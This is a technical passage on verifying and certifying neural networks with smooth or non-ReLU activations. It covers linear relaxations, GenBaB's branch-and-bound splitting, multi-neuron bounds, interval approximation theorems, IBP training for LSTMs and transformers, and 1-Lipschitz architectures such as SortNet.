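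For sine, they first try the chord and keep it if it is valid. On short intervals the function is often S-shaped, so the same tangents work. A long interval can contain several troughs. A falling lower line touches the first trough, a rising one touches the last, and the horizontal line at −1 touches all of them. The touching point moves continuously through the first trough and jumps to the last one when the line is horizontal. The line itself still changes continuously, so gradient steps work.

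Each of these constructions needed its own derivation. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) aim to avoid this work in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, with a method that needs only a set of critical points or a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change.

For any slope a, the lowest line that bounds an activation function σ from above on an interval has an intercept equal to the maximum of σ(z) − az over that interval. In principle, knowing either the critical points of this difference or a Lipschitz constant for it is enough to compute a valid intercept. If the critical points are known, one only needs to compare the values there and at the endpoints. With only a Lipschitz constant, one can evaluate the difference on a grid and add a safety margin to the largest value. For example, if the difference changes by at most 2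 per unit and the grid spacing is 0.01, a margin of 0.01 is enough.

### Products, division and softmax

Some networks multiply or divide quantities that both depend on the input. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence step by step and multiplies its stored values by the outputs of sigmoid neurons, called gates. A transformer compares the parts of its input by multiplying vectors computed from them, and turns the results into weights with softmax. Bounding these operations requires planes in several variables instead of lines in one variable.

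For a product xy with x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the planes follow from the signs of the distances to the ends. Since x − a and y − c are never negative, neither is their product, and expanding it gives

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

The distances to the upper ends, b − x and d − y, give a second lower plane, dx + by − bd. Pairing one variable's distance to its lower end with the other's distance to its upper end gives two upper planes in the same way. Shi and colleagues mix the two lower planes with an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and do the same with the two upper planes. Any such mixture is sound because both planes are.

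Suppose a gate x lies in [0, 1] and a stored value y lies in [−1, 1]. The planes −x and x + y − 1 bound the product xy from below, and the planes x and y − x + 1 bound it from above. At the centre of the box, the product is 0 and each plane is off by 0.5. In general, the gap between an upper and a lower plane at the centre is half the product of the two widths, so halving the range of x only halves the gap.

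Softmax divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. Shi and colleagues list exponentials and division separately in the table of nonlinearities in their experiments. The exponential is convex, as is 1/x for positive x, so chords bound both functions from above and tangents bound them from below. Multiplying the numerator by the reciprocal of the denominator then completes the division.

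Bounding the parts of a function separately can give very loose bounds. For two scores in [−1, 1], plain interval arithmetic gives the first softmax weight an upper bound of e/(2e⁻¹) ≈ 3.7, although a weight can never exceed 1. This happens because the numerator also occurs in the denominator, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent. Rewriting the weight as the sigmoid of the difference between the scores gives its exact range, [0.12, 0.88]. A verifier can therefore get different bounds from mathematically equal formulas.

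### What one split achieves

A smooth function can have a tighter relaxation than ReLU before any split. The following table gives the smallest possible area between two bounding lines on [−1, 1], before and after a split at zero.

| Activation | Area before the split | Area after the split |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| SiLU | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Tanh | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On this interval, the relaxation of tanh has less than a quarter of the area of ReLU's. ReLU's advantage is that splitting the interval at zero makes its relaxation exact. The same split removes only about a quarter of the area for tanh, and four equal pieces would still leave an area of about 0.04.

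These areas describe single neurons, and networks with different activations also learn different weights, so the areas cannot show which kind of network is easier to verify. They explain why branch-and-bound on networks without ReLU has to choose carefully both which neuron to split and where to split it.

### How GenBaB chooses a split

GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' framework, extends branch-and-bound to general nonlinearities and is part of α,β-CROWN. It first tries to prove the property without splitting. If this fails, it splits the range of a value that feeds one or more nonlinear operations. In an LSTM, for instance, the cell state feeds both a tanh and a product, so one split tightens the bounds on both.

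For ReLU, zero is the only sensible place to cut the range. For other functions, the middle of the range can be a poor choice. On [0, 4], the lines bounding tanh enclose an area of 1.86. Cutting at the middle, 2, reduces this to 0.59, while cutting at about 1.3 reduces it to 0.34, because tanh bends mostly on the left and is almost flat beyond 2.

GenBaB chooses the cut p that minimises the total area between the bounding lines on [l, p] and [p, u]. Doing this during the search would be slow, so GenBaB computes the best cuts once for each network and stores them in a table. To build the table, it takes pairs of end points from a fine grid between −5 and 5 and tries cuts in steps of 0.01. During verification, it looks up the nearest pair, or uses the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. For products, the area becomes a volume and the step is 0.1. If a value feeds several operations, GenBaB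 adds their areas or volumes. Building the table took between 49 and 112 seconds for the four activations tested, and about 12 minutes for LSTMs and vision transformers.

GenBaB chooses which neuron to split using a score that estimates the new output bound for each half of a possible split. Computing the real bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB updates only the lines directly behind the candidate neuron. This gives a bound on the margin of the form m ≥ Az + c, where z is the value to be split. GenBaB then replaces z with a linear bound it saved during the first attempt, which is written in terms of the network's input. This skips all the layers in between.

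Suppose the result for one half of a split is m ≥ −0.4z + 0.3, and the saved bound is z ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.2 with x₁ in [−1, 1]. Substituting gives m ≥ 0.22 − 0.2x₁, which is at least 0.02. BaBSR, the older rule for ReLU networks, drops the z term when extended to other functions. It would estimate the bound at 0.3 and greatly overstate the benefit of the split.

### Results by activation

Shi and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training at a radius of 1/255, and mostly verified them at the same radius. They removed every image that plain CROWN could certify and every image on which PGD succeeded, then kept at most 100 of the rest. The table shows how many of these were verified within 300 seconds each. These numbers are not certified accuracies, because they leave out the easy images and the known failures.

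| Activation and size | No splitting | BaBSR, cut in the middle | New score, cut in the middle | New score and chosen cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

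Here 4 × 100 means four layers of 100 neurons. The score accounts for most of the gain over basic splitting, especially for sine. Choosing the cuts in advance adds eight images for the smaller GELU network but at most one for sigmoid and tanh. On the larger GELU network, the full method does no better than the basic one.

Making each layer five times wider cuts the number verified by more than half for all three activations tested at both sizes. Even the larger networks have only about 2,000 neurons, far fewer than the certifiably trained ReLU networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified.

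Tests at larger radii covered only the 4 × 100 networks. At 2/255, splitting raised the count from 11 to 65 for sine and from 39 to 65 for GELU. At 8/255, sine still gained 20 images, but GELU rose only from 34 to 35. A small residual network with GELU gained more than the 4 × 100 GELU network at 2/255, rising from 24 to 74.

On the eight MNIST networks, splitting helped less, adding between one and nine verified images on six of them and none on the other two. Shi and colleagues suspect that the starting bounds were too loose, since these networks had not been trained for robustness. Their comparison also included a sigmoid network on which Wu and others had reported 96 verified images out of 100 with another verifier, but PGD attacks left at most 92 that could be safe. If the settings matched, at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

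### Transformers, LSTMs and power flow

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Shi and colleagues trained vision transformers that contain ReLUs, products, divisions, squares, square roots and exponentials. The power-flow model is VNN-COMP's power-grid benchmark, in which the network computes operating plans for power plants. The last column below counts the instances for which PGD found no counterexample.

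| Model | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | Possibly safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power flow | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

GenBaB verifies far more instances than the version without splitting, but splitting the ReLUs alone accounts for nearly all of the gain. Splitting the other operations as well adds one or two instances per model. On the power flow benchmark it adds one, so that every instance is verified. Splitting only the ReLUs with an older score designed for ReLU verifies 18 instances on that benchmark, so the new score contributes more there than the new kinds of split.

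The LSTMs contain no ReLUs, and they gained little. The count rose from 16 to 20 out of 100 for one CIFAR-10 model, from 9 to 14 out of 100 for another, and from 82 to 84 out of a possible 98 for an MNIST model. Together with the transformer results, this suggests that splitting works well for activations with one input but much less well for products.

A better relaxation of softmax may help more. Wei and others had derived bounds for softmax as a whole and tested them on single-layer attention networks for MNIST. On the largest network, their method verified 206 of 500 images. α,β-CROWN, which uses general bounds, verified 176 without splitting, and GenBaB, which adds splitting, verified 232. A verifier could combine the specialised bounds with splitting.

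### Bounding several neurons or inputs together

All the lines above bound each nonlinear operation separately, which loses some tightness. Multi-neuron relaxations recover part of it for ReLU, and they can be applied to other functions too. *PRIMA* (2021) approximates the convex hull of small groups of neurons, and supports ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and max pooling. It splits each hull computation into lower-dimensional problems because finding the exact hull soon takes too much computation as the groups grow.

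Ma, Wang and Bai (2025), in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, replace the curved function with functions made of two straight pieces. Such a function bends only once, like ReLU, so its convex hull over a group of inputs is much easier to approximate. Their method, WraAct, covers sigmoid, tanh, max pooling, leaky ReLU and ELU, a variant of ReLU with an exponential curve below zero. They report that it is 400 times faster and 150 times more precise on average than an earlier method that cuts functions into segments, and that it uses half as many constraints. WraAct handles groups of up to eight inputs within ten seconds.

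WraAct verified over 40 of 100 benchmark samples, compared with under 10 for single-neuron bounds, and up to 20 more than PRIMA. PRIMA is a fairly weak baseline, however. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, α,β-CROWN with tuned single-neuron lines and no splitting had verified 4 to 39 more images than PRIMA on each of the eight MNIST networks. Tuning the lines to the property can evidently matter more than bounding neurons jointly.

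*Support Triangle Machine* (2025) converts existing single-neuron approximations into multi-neuron approximations. This could save much of the effort of designing multi-neuron approximations for each new activation function.

Another option is to bound a single neuron together with the affine map in front of it. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1], the ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], so the usual upper line gives ½(x₁ + x₂). At (1, 0) this bound is ½, but the neuron outputs 0. The tightest concave upper bound in x₁ and x₂ is min(x₁, x₂), which is exact at all four corners of the box.

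Formulas for this limit already existed for convex activations. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) extends these formulas to S-shaped activations. After rescaling, every input lies in [0, 1] and every weight is positive. As in one dimension, the limit equals the function itself once the neuron's input passes the touching point.

Below that point, the procedure scales the input vector until its largest coordinate is 1. If the scaled vector passes the touching point, the bound is the same straight line as in one dimension. If not, the procedure fixes the largest coordinate at 1 and solves the same problem with one fewer input. A neuron with n inputs therefore needs at most n one-dimensional bounds, even though the full hull can have exponentially many faces when the activation is piecewise linear. The lower bound for an S-shaped function follows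 by reflecting the function.

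## Training for tight bounds without ReLU

Most certified training losses need only a valid output interval from each activation function, so they work unchanged with tanh, GELU or SoftPlus, the smooth function log(1 + eˣ). But the usual initialisation and several regularisers depend on the shape of ReLU, so they must be redefined for other activations.

### What each loss needs from the activation

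*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand et al., 2024) gives the IBP recursion for any increasing activation. For GELU and SiLU, IBP only has to check the function's minimum in addition to the interval's endpoints. SABR, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP add an attack, which needs only gradients. The distillation term in AD-CERT compares class probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the activation either.

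The initialisation that Shi and colleagues designed for IBP training assumes that an activation halves the average width of an interval, which is what ReLU does in an untrained network. Suppose instead that the activation multiplies the width by c. For a layer with n inputs, the widths then stay constant if the random weights have standard deviation

√(π/2) / (c·n).

With c = ½ this is the ReLU formula. Tanh has a slope close to 1 near zero, so narrow intervals there keep almost their full width, and the weights must be half as large as for ReLU. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so its weights can be at least twice as large as for ReLU.

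The stability loss, the area term and the balancing term all distinguish active neurons from inactive ones. Neurons with smooth activations don't have these two states. Their closest equivalent is saturation, where the function is almost flat. For tanh, the input interval [−1, 1] gives an output interval of width 1.52, while [2, 4] gives one of width 0.035. A new balancing term could therefore compare neurons whose outputs saturate near 1 with those whose outputs saturate near −1.

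The area term could be redefined as the area between two bounding lines, but with tanh the penalty would also favour neurons whose output hardly changes. An active ReLU neuron has zero area however wide its interval is, so its output can vary without penalty. A tanh neuron with a wide interval has a small area only if it is saturated.

Smooth networks would probably also need a larger weight on the certified part of a mixed loss, which would lower standard accuracy. ReLU networks can use a very small weight at small radii because much of the proof comes from branch-and-bound, but in smooth networks no split makes a neuron's relaxation exact, even with GenBaB.

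### Interval approximation theorems

These losses can succeed only if accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that such ReLU networks exist. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set and any δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network for which the output interval computed by IBP on every box B in the set contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ], where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B.

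Because every trained network is a continuous function, there is always a second network that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify about as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find this second network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

The theorem is possible because networks that compute the same function can have different interval bounds. Take the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ReLU networks for it are

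1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

On [0, 2], IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. The outer ReLU in the second formula cuts off the negative values that IBP would otherwise include.

The proof uses the same trick on a large scale, cutting the graph of f into thin horizontal slices and building a small network for each, with its output clipped to [0, 1]. On a given box, the networks for slices well below the graph return exactly 1, and those for slices well above it return exactly 0. Only two slices at each end of f's range on the box can add error, and each adds at most its own height.

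In an example with five slices, the function f(x) = −x³ + 3x ranges over [−2, 2] on the box [−1, 1], and IBP on the constructed network gives [−2, 1.2], which is within the permitted error of 1.6. The interval is sound for the network, but it misses some values of f because the network only approximates f.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to activations called squashable. An activation t is squashable if it never decreases and levels off on both sides, as sigmoid and tanh do, or if copies of t can be combined into such a function. For ReLU, SoftPlus and ELU, t(1 − t(−x)) is such a function. GELU and SiLU decrease in places, but the theorem may extend to them because the proof does not need an increasing function.

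Multiplying the input of a squashable function by a large number makes the function close to a step function, and step functions can replace the clipped pieces in the ReLU proof. For example, sigmoid(100x) maps the interval [0.1, 1] to values within 0.00005 of 1, so the output interval has almost no width.

Neither theorem shows that training finds such networks. The constructions place small bumps on a grid over the input space, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Steep steps are also hard for gradient descent. At x = 0.5, the slope of sigmoid(100x) is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so a training example there would have almost no effect on where the step lies.

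Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues also proved that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They studied how hard it is to estimate a network's lowest and highest output to within δ when its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least ½, guessing ½ for both is enough. For any smaller δ, the problem is harder than NP-complete problems. An efficient way to convert any network into one with tight interval bounds would solve it efficiently, since a single IBP pass through the converted network would give the answer.

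This result concerns the worst case over all networks. A classifier needs tight bounds only on small boxes around realistic images, so the result does not rule out successful training. The convergence proof for IBP training described earlier doesn't apply to smooth activations, because Wang, Shi and colleagues assumed ReLU, the activation researchers typically use with IBP.

### A ramp as the activation

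For ReLU, t(1 − t(−x)) is a ramp that is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Lyu and others (2021) used a ramp with adjustable parameters as the activation itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues list Lyu and others' method among those based at least partly on IBP.

A ramp suits interval bounds because it is flat at two heights. A ReLU neuron outputs an interval of zero width only when it is off. So a neuron that is off for one group of images and active for another passes on its full interval width for the second group. With a ramp from 0 to 1, the same neuron can output exactly 0 for the first group and exactly 1 for the second. This could reduce the pressure in IBP training to switch neurons off for every image.

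The ramp is made of straight segments, so complete verification remains possible, but a verifier has to split each neuron at up to two points instead of one.

### Word substitutions, LSTMs and transformers

Many text classifiers are LSTMs or transformers, which contain smooth functions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues trained several kinds of text classifier with IBP. Their attacker may replace any of the words in a text with similar ones, such as "best" with "better" or "films" with "movies". A 100-word text with two substitutes for each word has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, versions, so adding some of them to the training data covers only a tiny fraction.

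A classifier represents each word as a vector, so IBP can start from the smallest box that contains the vectors of all permitted words at a position. If "best" is (1.0, 0.2) and "better" is (0.8, 0.3), the box is [0.8, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. The box also contains points that match neither word, such as (1.0, 0.3), which adds some slack before the first layer.

In an LSTM, IBP bounds the product of a gate and a stored value by the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. For a gate in [0.2, 0.8] and a stored value in [−1, 0.5], the result is [−0.8, 0.4]. IBP repeats this calculation at every word, so looseness in the bounds can build up over a long text.

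Jia and colleagues used IBP to train a model that ignores word order, a convolutional network, an LSTM and an attention-based model. All four were provably robust on a large fraction of the test examples. The paper reports 75 percent adversarial accuracy both on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and on SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related. The published abstract gives 12 percent for ordinary training and 41 percent for data augmentation. Other copies of the abstract give 8 and 35 percent, but the gap is large in both versions. Adversarial accuracy usually means accuracy under an attack, so the share of examples certified as robust may be somewhat lower than 75 percent.

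Linear relaxation can also train such models. Xu and colleagues used their automatically derived bounds to train a transformer and two deep image architectures, DenseNet and ResNeXt, none of which earlier methods of this kind supported. Their text experiments covered both LSTMs and transformers. They also bounded the effect of changing the weights instead of the inputs, and used these bounds to create a network whose loss provably stays nearly flat around its trained weights.

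### Set-based training with zonotopes

Zonotopes are another alternative to intervals, and DiffAI had already used them in training. A zonotope represents every neuron as a linear function of shared variables plus an error term. Kaulen and colleagues describe CORA, a tool in VNN-COMP 2025 that can train networks by propagating zonotopes for a whole batch of inputs at once on a GPU. Koller and others developed this approach, known as set-based training. The size of the output set measures how much the output can change, so a loss can penalise that size directly.

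The tanh version of the two-neuron example shows what zonotopes can gain. On [−2, 2], tanh(z) stays within 0.283 of the line 0.482z. Adding the two neurons cancels x₂ and gives

y ≤ 0.964x₁ + 0.565 ≤ 1.53.

For the tanh network, IBP gives an upper bound of 1.93, and the true maximum is 1.52. With ReLU instead, the zonotope bound is 3 against a true maximum of 2, so zonotopes happen to fit the tanh network much better.

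Tighter sets take more computation and memory than intervals because every neuron with a curved activation adds an error variable that later layers must track. They may also be harder to train with. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds produced worse networks at large radii, but their experiments do not show whether this also happens with smooth activations.

### Deep networks and the SoftPlus experiment

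For large transformers, depth may be a greater obstacle to IBP training than the activation function. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT, a pre-trained transformer, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. The paper's own method, CISS, smooths the predictions instead of propagating intervals. It certified 76.45 percent on IMDB and 90.58 percent on YELP reviews.

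De Palma, Durand and colleagues measured the same growth in untrained ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, at a radius of 24/255. The average IBP loss was about 11,000 for a five-layer convolutional network, 870,000 for a seven-layer one and 2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers. A network that gives all ten classes the same score has a loss of 2.3.

The choice of loss matters more at this depth than in the shallow networks that certified training normally uses. At a radius of 8/255, Exp-IBP reached almost 20 percent certified accuracy on the residual network using IBP bounds alone, while MTL-IBP certified practically nothing. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the attack loss and the IBP loss, so with its weight of α = 0.1, halving the IBP loss lowers the total loss by about 7 percent, however large the IBP loss is.

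MTL-IBP instead adds the attack loss and the IBP loss. Because the IBP loss started at 10¹⁷, it needed a weight of around 10⁻¹⁵ to keep it from overwhelming the attack loss. Once the IBP loss has fallen to 100, the same weight makes its contribution negligible, and the bounds stop improving. Gradually increasing the radius and the weight allowed larger weights and lower IBP losses, but MTL-IBP still did not reach a useful certified accuracy.

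The paper then replaced every ReLU in the residual network with SoftPlus to test the network's resistance to attacks rather than to certify it. The experiment concerns catastrophic overfitting, a failure in which a network adversarially trained with a one-step attack learns to resist that attack while its accuracy under PGD falls almost to zero. The one-step attack here is FGSM, which moves each input coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

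Besides MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, the test included ForwAbs, a cheaper regulariser that the same paper introduced. ForwAbs starts with the width 2ε for every input coordinate, multiplies by |W| at each layer and ignores the activations:

d₁ = 2ε·|W₁|·1, dₖ = |Wₖ|·dₖ₋₁,

where 1 is a vector of ones. The loss is the attack loss plus λ times the sum of the final widths. In the two-neuron example, d₁ is (4, 4) and the final width is 8, twice the width of the IBP interval [0, 4]. ForwAbs takes one pass through the network instead of the two that IBP needs. A strong L1 penalty did not lower the IBP loss to a comparable extent.

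ForwAbs gives an upper limit on the IBP width for any activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as ReLU, SoftPlus and tanh. For the sigmoid, it overestimates the width at least fourfold at every activation. GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so the limit can fail unless ForwAbs multiplies by that factor at each activation.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues trained the SoftPlus network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a radius of 24/255. FGSM training alone was highly vulnerable to catastrophic overfitting on both datasets, and adding any of the three methods prevented it. As with ReLU, preventing it required a much lower IBP loss than FGSM training produces.

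The experiment shows that these losses can be optimised in a deep network with a smooth activation, but it gives no certified accuracy. The loss weights were also chosen on the test images, as in the paper's ReLU experiment. Accuracy under attack is low at this radius in any case. With ReLU and a stronger one-step attack in training, the same architecture reached 13.67 percent with Exp-IBP and 12.92 percent with ForwAbs, while training on a ten-step PGD attack gave 15.83 percent.

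### Networks that limit sensitivity by design

The methods so far tighten bounds by changing the weights during training. Another approach is to choose an architecture whose outputs cannot change quickly with the input, whatever its weights. A network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if changing every input coordinate by at most ε changes every output by at most ε. The margin between the predicted class and another class is the difference between their outputs, so it changes by at most 2ε. If the margin on the original image is above 2ε, no such change to the input can change the prediction to the other class. For ε = 8/255, the margin must be above 16/255, or about 0.063, and checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network.

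An affine layer has this property if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1. ReLU preserves the property, but combining it with such layers is too restrictive. For example, the function |x| is 1-Lipschitz and equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the two output weights add up to 2. Halving them to meet the limit gives only |x|/2.

No other ReLU network under this limit computes |x| either. The network's slope can reach 1 or −1 only where every contributing neuron is active. To match |x|, all of them would have to be active on both sides of zero, and the network would then compute a straight line.

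GroupSort avoids this problem. It divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. If no value changes by more than ε, no sorted value does either, so sorting preserves the property. Sorting the pair (x, −x) puts |x| in the upper position, and an output weight of 1 is enough to select it. Baader and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and others that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. The 1-Lipschitz functions are a smaller class than the continuous functions that the interval theorems cover.

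SortNet builds its neurons from ℓ∞ distances. The basic distance neuron outputs the largest difference |xᵢ − wᵢ| between an input coordinate and its weight. If each input coordinate changes by at most ε, so does the output. SortNet generalises this by sorting the differences and taking a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Wang, Shi and colleagues also mention a hybrid by Zhang and others (2021) that places 1-Lipschitz distance layers before layers bounded by IBP, so the intervals start to widen only in the later layers.

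The table compares SortNet with plain IBP training and AD-CERT, using values from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Each entry gives standard and certified accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.25 / 98.53 | 99.01 / 98.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 98.46 / 93.40 |
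| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 67.72 / 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet has 4.6 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT, and higher standard accuracy too. Its certified accuracy is 8 points lower than AD-CERT's at 2/255 and 10 points lower on Tiny ImageNet. Apart from the result at 8/255, its certified accuracy is within two points of that of plain IBP training. This may be because SortNet imposes the same limit on sensitivity at every radius, while AD-CERT can reduce the weight of its IBP term when the radius is small.

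Distance neurons are also hard to train. The output of a basic distance neuron depends on only one coordinate at a time, so each training example changes only one of its weights. The AD-CERT paper mentions such sparse gradients and the lack of smoothness as an open issue for combining 1-Lipschitz architectures with certified training.

SortNet differs from the ReLU networks in its whole architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of the activation. Its sorting and absolute-value operations are also piecewise linear, like the ramp and GroupSort. SortNet's lead at 8/255 is therefore evidence that a network without ReLU can beat ReLU networks at that radius, but not that networks with smooth activations can.
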